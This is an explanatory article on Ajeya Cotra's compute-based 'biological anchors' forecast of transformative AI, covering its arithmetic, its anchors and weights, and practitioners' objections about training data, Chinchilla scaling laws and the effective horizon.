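# Machine learning practitioners' objections to AI timeline forecasts based on computing power

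## How a compute-based forecast works and who disputed it

A compute-based forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The forecaster works out how much computation it would take to train a system with that ability, and then the year in which somebody could pay for it. The fullest example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. She posted it as a draft in September 2020, with a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI (TAI). According to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020.

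Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra defines it by its effect on economic growth. She told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that the world economy now doubles about every twenty-five years and that transformative AI would make it double every two and a half. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when such AI would arrive because the answer affected how much money should go to AI and how soon the spending had to produce results. It had been working on the guess that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%.

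### Parameters, training runs and FLOP

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) gives the example of voice recognition, in which the network receives a recording, guesses the words, and then receives the correct transcript, repeating this millions of times. The whole process is called a training run.

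Each adjustment to a model during training requires arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP per second is a speed, like kilometres per hour, whereas FLOP is a total, like distance. Forecasters write these large numbers in powers of ten, so 1e15 means a one followed by fifteen zeros. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

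For a sense of scale, OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. Cotra treats it as the largest training run of 2019.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of the forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander cites a Japanese supercomputer that does 1e17 FLOP per second, enough to run ten models of the size Cotra has in mind. Training one of them would take the same machine about 300,000 years, by the lowest of her neural-network estimates.

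### Compute required against compute available

The forecast compares two quantities for each future year.

Compute required = the 2020 requirement ÷ the gain from better algorithms since 2020

Compute available = FLOP per dollar × the largest sum anyone would spend on one run

Somebody can afford to train a transformative model once the compute they can buy exceeds the compute that training requires. The 2020 requirement is the compute that would have been enough if researchers had been limited to the ideas and network designs of 2020 and had a few years to prepare the run. Nobody can measure this number, and most of Cotra's work goes into estimating it.

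The other inputs are trends. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, researchers at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because progress is easier on a simple, well-understood task. Her rate proved too slow. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, and she assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most anyone would spend on one run would be $1 billion in 2025, doubling roughly every two years after that until it leveled off at about 1% of a large country's output. That is on the order of a trillion dollars, which spending reaches around 2050 in her central case.

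None of the trends continues forever. Computing hardware improved by twelve orders of magnitude in seventy-five years, and Cotra allows for six more this century. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" in estimating the point at which algorithms will stop improving.

A rough calculation of how the comparison changes over time starts from a 2020 requirement of 3e34 FLOP, Cotra's median for a task of medium length, and assumes that both the requirement and the price of compute halve every two and a half years.

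| Year | Compute required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest spend | Compute available (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2e33 | 1.6e18 | $6 billion | 1e28 |
| 2040 | 1e32 | 2.6e19 | $100 billion | 3e30 |
| 2050 | 7e30 | 4e20 | $1 trillion | 4e32 |

In 2030, the compute that the projected budget can buy falls short of the requirement by a factor of more than 100,000. The shortfall drops to a factor of about 40 by 2040, and the budget can buy more than enough compute by 2050, so it first meets the requirement in the mid-2040s. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets each close the gap by a factor of roughly 200 between 2030 and 2050, so an error in the rate of any one of them moves the date by years.

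Cotra spreads her probability over a range of compute requirements spanning about 22 orders of magnitude, whereas this table uses a single requirement. For each year, she adds up the probability assigned to the requirements that would be affordable by then. This total rises over time, and the median is the year in which it passes one half.

She uses this method to estimate when one very large training run for a single model will become affordable, and treats that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She says transformative AI could come earlier if many specialised systems together transform the economy before anyone can train a single model that does it alone. It could also come later, if the money is available but the data and training environments are not. According to Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, she thought the method was probably too aggressive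 for the next few years, too conservative more than fifty years out, and most useful in between.

### The central estimate, step by step

Cotra estimates the computation needed to train a neural network by multiplying how much arithmetic it does per second, how many seconds it must act to produce one useful piece of feedback, and how many such pieces it needs.

The first comes from the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, had just finished a report estimating that matching a brain would take between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP per second. The central argument is that the brain has something like 1e15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP, which gives about 1e15 FLOP per second. People who object to this step mostly think that the brain does more computation elsewhere, such as inside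 the nerve cells. Cotra answers that there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so each cell would have to do a great deal of computation to change the total.

She then raises the figure by one order of magnitude, to 1e16. She reasons that a transformative model would not need every ability of the human brain, which might reduce the requirement tenfold, but that human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. Her example is the camera, which has fewer effective pixels than the eye and takes far more energy to make. The adjustment is a judgement, and she gives it a wide margin.

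Next Cotra needs the number of parameters, because bigger models need more data. In ordinary networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 FLOP per input. To keep up with human speech or reaction times, the model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second has between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centres her distribution on 3e14, a little below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

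Cotra estimates the amount of training data using a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Her main source was a 2020 paper on language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. In her version, the number of training examples grows as the parameter count raised to the power 0.8, slightly more slowly than the parameter count itself. For 3e14 parameters this comes to about 1e13 examples. The estimate is rough, because a smaller calculation elsewhere in the draft uses 1,700 times the parameter count to the power 0.8, which for a model of this size gives more than 6e14 examples, nearly two orders of magnitude more.

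Multiplying 1e16 FLOP per second by 1e13 examples gives 1e29 FLOP for each second an example lasts. Cotra's own distributions centre nearer 1e30. The total also depends on the length of an example, and this makes the estimate unreliable.

She calls this length the effective horizon: how long a model must act before it gets one piece of useful feedback. A language model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A program that plays StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes to learn whether it won, and a student with a hard problem in a mathematics textbook may work for an hour before turning to the answer at the back. For an animal under natural selection the wait is most of a lifetime. The total changes in direct proportion:

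| Effective horizon | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1e29 to 1e30 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 1e35 to 1e36 | $1 million trillion to $10 million trillion |

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and finds every value from one second to several years plausible. The argument for a long horizon is that a model that transforms the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and existing training methods are far from achieving that. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of some 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a human at almost any language-based job. Evolution presumably selected animals for efficient learning, with feedback once per generation. If training has to reproduce that selection, each training example would last months or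 years.

Cotra gives several reasons why a short horizon might be enough. Human overseers can reward promising steps without waiting for the outcome. A long chain of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its skill in close combat made up for middling strategy. Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that simply predicting what comes next would account for most of the computation used in training.

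Karnofsky reports that the draft's technical reviewers found its treatment of task length the most contentious part, and that some of them thought that treatment was far too conservative.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra splits the uncertainty among separate anchors, which are biological quantities that guide her guess at how much compute transformative AI needs. Three of her six anchors are the neural-network estimate above with a short, medium or long horizon. The short range goes up to about 17 minutes, the medium one to about a week and a half, and the long one, which overlaps with the medium one, to 32 years.

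The lifetime anchor treats childhood as a training run. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 1e24 FLOP. Cotra centres this hypothesis a thousand times higher because models need far more data than children do. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumes about 1e21 creatures alive at any moment, each with roughly the brain of a nematode worm, over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP. The genome anchor lies between these. It keeps the brain's computing speed and the long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes and researchers might do the same.

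| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than any anchor | 10% |

Before combining the anchors, she lowered the probability of small compute requirements. She reasoned that if a transformative model needed only as much compute as AlphaStar, some company would already have built one. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero and applied a discount that shrank as requirements rose to 1e27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, but barely changed the anchors with high compute requirements. People who expected AI within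 a few years told her that this ruled out their view in advance, and she conceded to Filan that it did to a degree.

Cotra set the weights from the top down. She thought it about 90% likely that a training run using no more computation than evolution would be enough, and about 80% likely that one using no more than the long-horizon network anchor would be. She then allocated the rest by judgement. For the last 10%, where no anchor is enough, she assumed no transformative AI this century. The combined forecast gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 because she thought the reasons for an earlier and a later date roughly cancelled out. She told Filan that most of the criticism she received concerned the weights.

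Tom Davidson, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023. In Cotra's version, the trends in price, spending and algorithms don't depend on what AI itself is doing. In Davidson's, chips and algorithms improve faster as AI takes over part of the work of improving them, and AI that earns money attracts more investment. He mainly wanted to estimate the speed of what forecasters call takeoff, the transition from AI that does a modest share of people's mental work to AI that could readily do practically all of it. Like Cotra, he assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train such AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. He starts from her estimate of that amount, so any error in it carries over into his dates.

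### The authors and their critics

Machine learning practitioners helped shape Cotra's forecast, so the dispute was not simply between outside forecasters and engineers. Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, but in her job advising a foundation she was a generalist forecaster, as Davidson was. Her technical advisors were highly regarded practitioners, and the draft grew out of discussions with two of them. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and went on to run the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano holds a doctorate in computer science and had worked on language models at OpenAI. Cotra warns that neither man necessarily shares her conclusions. Her scaling law and her starting figure for algorithmic progress also came from measurements by OpenAI researchers.

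Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic who did most to make the draft famous, is a largely self-taught theorist of AI risk rather than a machine learning practitioner. He expected AI much sooner than 2050, and in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works* he rejected the whole practice of using biology to predict when AI will arrive. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the draft explicitly does not make. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that far less compute could easily be enough, had a background in philosophy. David Roodman, who wrote a long set of comments, is an economist and a colleague of Cotra's.

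Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in machine learning when he reran Cotra's code with his own inputs and got earlier dates, which he reported in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He later put his median for human-level AI at 2030 or before. He did not reject the method, but said he was unsure how much weight it deserved. *AI timelines by bio anchors*, an index of the debate, lists these pieces alongside work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and asked its own panel about several of Cotra's inputs.

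Other sceptics thought the date too early. The objection Karnofsky heard most often from them was that trial-and-error training will never produce human reasoning, however large the model. Its best-known proponent is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Cotra expected some machine learning researchers to estimate that the computing power required exceeds all the computation evolution performed. Objections came from inside and outside the field, and people with technical training argued for both earlier and later dates.

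Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the method assumes that compute is a key bottleneck to progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, says the framework treats it as one. An enthusiastic review posted beneath Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, disagrees, arguing that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the 2020 requirement substantially and replace the trend in algorithms with one for gathering data. The arithmetic does allow this, but the dates that became famous used Cotra's inputs, and being able to adjust the framework to fit any objection doesn't help anyone decide which objections are right.

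Forecasting from compute came from within the field. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the brain's computing power with the falling price of hardware and expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Cotra traces the tradition to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Such forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks they assigned too much probability to those years because they counted the cost of a computer able to run a mind but not the cost of training, which finds the right program. In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Amodei and Hernandez showing that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012.

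In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement on a question in a field where one lacks the training or the evidence. The suspicion that the forecasters had strayed outside their field is a charge of this kind. Whether it holds can differ between objections. It depends on whether the objection rested on technical knowledge that Cotra and Davidson lacked, whether the people who train models agreed on it, and what has happened in the several years of training runs since.

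## Whether data runs out before computation does

Cotra's forecast counts the computation used to process each training example but not the cost of obtaining the example, so it assumes that anyone who can afford the computation also has the data. She acknowledged that missing datasets or training environments (simulated worlds or scored tasks in which a model practises) could make the date later, but she judged this unlikely enough to leave out of the main calculation.

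Cotra's formula of 1,700 × P^0.8 examples for a model with P parameters implies that doubling a model's size requires about 74% more data. The best-known measurements of the time, by Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI, implied only about 29% more. They had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.37.

She had reasons to think the data would be available. To automate a customer-service desk, a company could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, then on ratings from customers or supervisors. Ratings are expensive, but a small model can learn to predict them from a limited number of examples and then grade as many of a large model's attempts as needed. For skills that take months to show their value, she imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds. She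 expected that running an environment would take much less computation than running the model inside it.

Most of the forecast depends on those simulated worlds. If each example lasts a year, the middle of her long-horizon range, then 1e13 examples amount to 1e13 years of experience. No archive holds that much, and the eight billion people now alive would need more than a thousand years to live through it. A shortage of text therefore threatens the short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight, while the anchors with longer horizons need environments that existed in 2020 only at toy scale, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

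### The Chinchilla experiment

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the field had been training its language models on too little text. They studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token.

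In one set of runs they kept the size of the model fixed and varied the amount of text. In another they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size. Each budget gave a valley: the smallest models lacked capacity, the largest had read too little, and the lowest loss lay in between. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by using too little text.

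All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about three times larger. For the same increase, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to two things: Kaplan's group had trained every model on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, and most of those models were small.

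DeepMind then tested the rule by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score would be 63.4% by June 2023.

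The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the work from a partly reconstructed dataset, disputes the confidence intervals on the fitted formula but not the rule that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

When nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied with an estimate of its effect on Cotra's forecast. He said that data should grow in proportion to parameters instead of as their 0.8 power, which raises the compute needed for a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones by a factor of ten. On the trends in Cotra's central case, that delays the date by only about three years. In a later post,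 *chinchilla's wild implications*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the more serious consequence was that good text would soon become the bottleneck.

### How much text the forecast needs and how much there is

The gap between Cotra's formula and the newer rule is small for the models of 2020 and widens with size.

| Parameters | Tokens by Cotra's formula | Tokens at 20 per parameter |
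|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 0.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.7 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 43 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 300 trillion (Cotra's central model) | 650 trillion | 6,000 trillion |

Training a model with 3e14 parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 6e15 tokens. That is about nine times what her formula gives and 600 times the 1e13 examples that go with her central estimate. But the 1e13 figure was too low on any reading, since Meta trained Llama 3, a model thousands of times smaller, on 1.5e13 tokens in 2024.

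The compute estimate barely changes. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 3e14 parameters and 6e15 tokens need about 1e31 FLOP, which is the median Cotra had already given the short-horizon anchor. Her estimate of the training data for that anchor was far too low.

These figures extrapolate the rule far beyond the models it was fitted to. The largest model in the DeepMind fit was some 20,000 times smaller than Cotra's, and at high computing budgets the DeepMind researchers saw signs that the best model might be smaller than they had projected. The rule describes how to use a computing budget well, and it doesn't establish that any particular skill needs 3e14 parameters. A company with 1e31 FLOP and too little text to follow the rule would train a different model.

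*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much text is available for training. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text, or roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers judge that only 10% to 40% of this is worth training on, but that a model can usefully read the same text several times, which they count as multiplying the stock by up to five. After both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

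Cotra's central model would need 15 times that. Even the entire web, including the parts search engines cannot reach, holds only about 3.1e15 tokens before low-quality text is removed.

The stock of data is enough for a training run of about 5e28 FLOP if the developer follows the DeepMind rule. Under Cotra's spending projections, a developer could afford that run around 2033, more than a decade before one could afford to train a transformative model in her central case. Actual spending has grown faster than she assumed. Villalobos and colleagues project that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

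Developers can still lower the loss after that date by adding parameters. In the DeepMind formula, with D fixed, this shrinks the second term but not the third, however much compute the developer buys. Compute keeps its value only if something else can replace new text, so the later decades of Cotra's forecast depend on whether such a substitute exists.

### Adding a data limit to the forecast

In the discussion that followed Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, a researcher who had built benchmarks for language models made a broader version of the objection. He argued that language modelling was a lucky case, because people had already written the training data for predicting the next word, so it was obvious how to use more compute. If that approach stalled, he said, nobody knew what dataset would teach general intelligence, and he thought that question deserved as much analysis as compute had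 received.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the framework already accounted for this worry. Cotra assigns a 10% probability that no anchor is enough, and he interpreted about half of that as the chance that data is an overwhelming obstacle. Anyone who thinks it is more likely can enter a higher number, such as 25%, in her spreadsheet.

Raising the weight on worlds in which nothing works this century from 10% to 25% shrinks every other weight by a sixth. The chance of transformative AI by 2052 falls from 50% to about 42%, and the chance by 2100 falls from almost 80% to about two thirds. This lowers the chances for 2035 and 2095 in the same proportion, which a shortage of data is unlikely to do. A shortage would begin to limit progress at some level of compute and hold it back for some years, until somebody found a substitute. A weight on worlds in which nothing works this century can't represent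 that kind of delay. The user also has to choose the new weight, when the critic's complaint was that nobody had tried to estimate it.

So the reply shows that a data limit doesn't refute the framework, and concedes that the draft didn't analyze one. Kokotajlo more or less accepted this and said he would like to see data modelled explicitly. Karnofsky called the data limit one of the most compelling objections to the draft, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still found the dates reasonable. If compute became plentiful and data scarce, he expected the industry to turn its money and attention to data, and thought a determined industry would probably succeed.

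Kokotajlo also made a better argument, that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for a run can spend a tenth of that on 2,000 professionals, paid $100,000 a year for five years, to build training environments and collect examples. How much this helps depends on what the professionals produce. If they only typed, at 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, they would write about 70 billion words in five years, less than a third of the text used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing at that speed would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This output is only about a fifth as many tokens as the effective stock. By comparison, the compute for a 5e28 FLOP run would cost about $30 billion at the chip prices Cotra assumed for 2030.

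For bulk text, the assumption that data costs little compared with compute holds only while the text is free. The assumption is much more plausible if the 2,000 professionals write hard problems with checkable answers, or software in which a model can practise, because a model can attempt one good problem thousands of times. Adding 10% to the bill makes no difference to a forecast as uncertain as Cotra's.

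### Data that models make for themselves

By 2024, OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered training on such text, called synthetic data, one of the most promising ways around a shortage of human-written text, though they described the evidence as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on model output produce text that is more uniform and less like human writing, and additional synthetic data can make them worse. Mixing in human text reduces the damage.

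Training on machine-generated data has clearly succeeded where a program can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from synthetic problems alone. Neither system needed training data from people, because the rules of the game or the logic of the proof separated good attempts from bad ones.

Developers have since applied this method to language models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the so-called reasoning models. After training on text, such a model repeatedly attempts problems in mathematics or programming. A checker scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts serve as training data, so developers can use compute to produce more data. In 2025 and 2026, companies have hired specialists to write the problems and build the training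 environments, much as Kokotajlo said they would. The scarce resource is a reliable way to score attempts, which is easy to find for mathematics and code but not for running a business or settling a legal dispute.

Other sources of data help less than their size suggests. Private messages and posts on closed platforms may hold two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate their writers' privacy, and no single company has them all. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even full access would postpone the limit by only a year and a half. They also consider the world's images and video, equivalent to perhaps 1,650 trillion tokens, too few to prevent a shortage. Better training methods may matter more. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because newer methods learn more from each token, while training sets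 have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Nobody knows how much of that efficiency came from better use of data, but if most of it did, it could offset the end of new text.

### What practitioners knew and when

Cotra missed the Chinchilla result because finding it took hundreds of runs on expensive hardware, which nobody had done in 2020, not because she lacked training in machine learning. The leading laboratories made the same mistake, training GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on about 300 billion tokens each. Cotra had been more sceptical of the published scaling law than many of the people building on it. Her exponent of 0.8 was well above the 0.37 implied by OpenAI's measurements and fairly close to the 1 that DeepMind later found.

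The objection about environments did draw on a practitioner's experience. The critic had tried to build tests of language understanding and found it hard even to say what a good one would measure. Cotra had already raised the caveat about environments, but the critic's account of how hard the problem is affects how much weight to give it. He also reported that many young researchers in his field did not see compute as the issue, though he called this an impression from papers and Twitter. Dario Amodei, who had advised Cotra, took a milder view in 2023 and put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at 10%.

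The critic doubted that ordinary text contained enough signal to teach a subject like physics, and said he saw no sign of it in GPT-3. Later evidence went against him on this point, showing that ordinary text contained more than the models of 2020 had extracted. Chinchilla, with less than half as many parameters as GPT-3 and nearly five times as much training text, scored 67.6% on the MMLU exams, which include physics, against GPT-3's 43.9%.

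The DeepMind rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model at close to a hundred times the recommended ratio of text to model size. If the largest models used five times the recommended ratio, the text would run out about a year sooner, at 6e27 FLOP. The largest dataset that Villalobos and colleagues could document in 2024, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, was less than 1/25 of the effective stock. At the historical rate of growth, datasets would reach the size of that stock in a little under four years.

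## What the figure for one training run leaves out

Cotra's estimate covers only the compute for the training run that produces the finished model. Even with all the data it wanted, a company would need more compute than that to build a transformative model, because it has to run experiments first. It also uses compute each time someone gives the model work. Developers now split the training run itself into stages, first training a model to predict text (pretraining) and then training it further on particular tasks (post-training). Cotra's formula allows only one feedback delay for the whole run, and that delay can multiply the estimate by up to a billion.

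### The wait for feedback

The delay is what Cotra calls the effective horizon. It doubles if a change to a task doubles the data needed to tell whether a small adjustment improved the model. Her estimate of training compute therefore grows in proportion to the delay. The delay also adds calendar time. At human speed a year-long example takes a year, so Cotra expected that a long-horizon run would have to take the model through thousands of steps a second.

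One reader of the draft asked why the relation should be linear. He said he could estimate how data needs grow for an image classifier, but that reinforcement learning was harder to predict. Researchers had dismissed older versions of it because their data needs grew exponentially. Cotra agreed that the shape of the relation mattered a great deal, and said her doubt about it had led her to put more weight on both the short-horizon anchor and the possibility that no anchor is enough. She still predicted that a clean, artificial test would show a linear relation. For example, she expected that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would double the compute needed for training.

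### Learning long tasks from short ones

Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher who wrote a long summary of the draft, accepted the multiplier but argued that developers would mostly avoid it, because they could do most of the training on a short task, such as predicting the next word, and use a small number of long examples at the end.

He tried to estimate the saving from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which measured how much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model that then learns to write computer code. The measurements gave a formula:

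Data saved = 19,000 × (data on the new task)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

Larger models carry over more of what they learn in pretraining to a new task. Shah considered a long task whose horizon is ten million times that of the pretraining task. Training on it from scratch, with Cotra's 1e13 examples, takes ten million times as much compute as a short-horizon run. If the model is c times larger, pretraining takes c^1.8 times the compute, because the model needs c^0.8 times the data and each example takes c times the compute. But the number of long examples needed falls by a factor of roughly c^2.1. Total compute is lowest when the model is about 1,160 times larger, at the equivalent of 600,000 short-horizon runs instead of ten million.

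That saves a little over one order of magnitude. Shah had already allowed for a couple, so his median stayed near 2055. He called the calculation "super bogus". The constants come from one pair of tasks, text and code, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a transformative task. Nobody had tested the formula on models anywhere near that size.

Shah's calculation also counts the larger model size only during pretraining, but a model 1,160 times larger needs 1,160 times as much compute for each second it spends on the long task. With that included, his best case takes about thirty times as much compute as training from scratch. The option that uses the least compute is then to keep the model at its original size, where pretraining saves roughly an eighth. Taken at face value, the formula gives almost no support to the idea that pretraining lets a model learn long tasks with little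 compute.

The idea doesn't depend on the formula, though. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* argues that applying the multiplier using the length of the final task will overestimate the compute if most of the learning happens on short tasks. The multiplier may still hold for direct training, and models probably need some practice at longer horizons, so the compute needed depends on how much. Suppose a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second pretrains on 1e13 examples of one second each, for 1e29 FLOP, and then practises on tasks that last eight hours.

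| Eight-hour examples | Extra compute (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3e28 | about a third |
| 10 billion | 3e30 | 30 times |
| 10 trillion (no help from pretraining) | 3e33 | 30,000 times |

Nobody knew in 2020 which row was realistic, and the choice is worth five orders of magnitude.

Shah had a second reason to doubt the longest horizons. If teaching a model to learn as efficiently as a person proved too expensive, developers could train it directly on some transformative job. He reasoned that even in scientific research, a person produces something worth judging at least once a year. A year of 40-hour weeks is 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds. That is close to the bottom of Cotra's long range, and he thought that figure was a large overestimate.

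### An experiment on the horizon

OpenAI researchers later ran something close to the clean test that Cotra had in mind. For *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained models of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task with handwritten digits.

They first needed a better measure of progress. A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but a game score need not. In the shooting game StarPilot, a player who can score 10 needs little extra skill to score 20. So they replaced the score with the smallest amount of compute that would let any model in the family reach it, and called this intrinsic performance. It followed the same kind of law that Kaplan's group had found for language:

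I^(−β) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Ec/E)^αE

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of practice steps. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted for each game.

The digits let them set the horizon exactly. The model sees a digit, names it and learns at once whether it was right, and the next digit has nothing to do with the last. A sensible algorithm would credit each reward to the answer just given. Hilton and colleagues made the algorithm spread the credit over earlier answers as well, with a horizon h that they varied from 1 to 256, and counted how many digits a model had to see before it got 99% of them right. The count was close to a straight line, but not one that starts at zero:

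Examples needed = a + b × h

Each update to the model is noisy. Some of the noise is inherent in the task, and the rest comes from crediting the wrong answers, which gets worse as tasks get longer. Developers can average out the noise with more examples, so longer tasks require more data.

If the fixed part, a, is a thousand times b, stretching the horizon from 1 to 1,000 only doubles the data needed, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply it by a thousand. Her multiplier applies in full once the part that grows with the horizon is much larger than the fixed part, and it is unclear whether that happens in realistic tasks. The two-part formula also fit less well for short horizons and for large models.

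The toy task leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The model's actions don't change what it sees next, so it never has to explore, and it never goes long without a reward. Hilton made the same point in a discussion of the result. The fixed part of the compute requirement makes the total lower than Cotra's formula suggests, but rare rewards could make it higher, so whether readers should raise or lower their estimates depends on what they expected.

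Other results in the paper support parts of her method. Training compute followed power laws in these games, and the multiplier varied enormously between tasks. For efficient training, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with h = 1. Cotra had also assumed that simulated worlds would take little compute to run compared with the models inside them. Hilton and colleagues worked out that the compute for the environment no longer affects the calculation once the model is much larger than its environment.

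The weak point is the exponent that links a compute budget to the best model size. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across their tasks. Cotra's central model is some 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and over that distance the exponent makes a huge difference:

| Exponent | Extra compute for a model 1,700 times larger |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 120 million times |
| 0.5 (the Chinchilla rule) | 3 million times |
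| 0.56 (Cotra's formula) | 650,000 times |
| 0.8 | 11,000 times |

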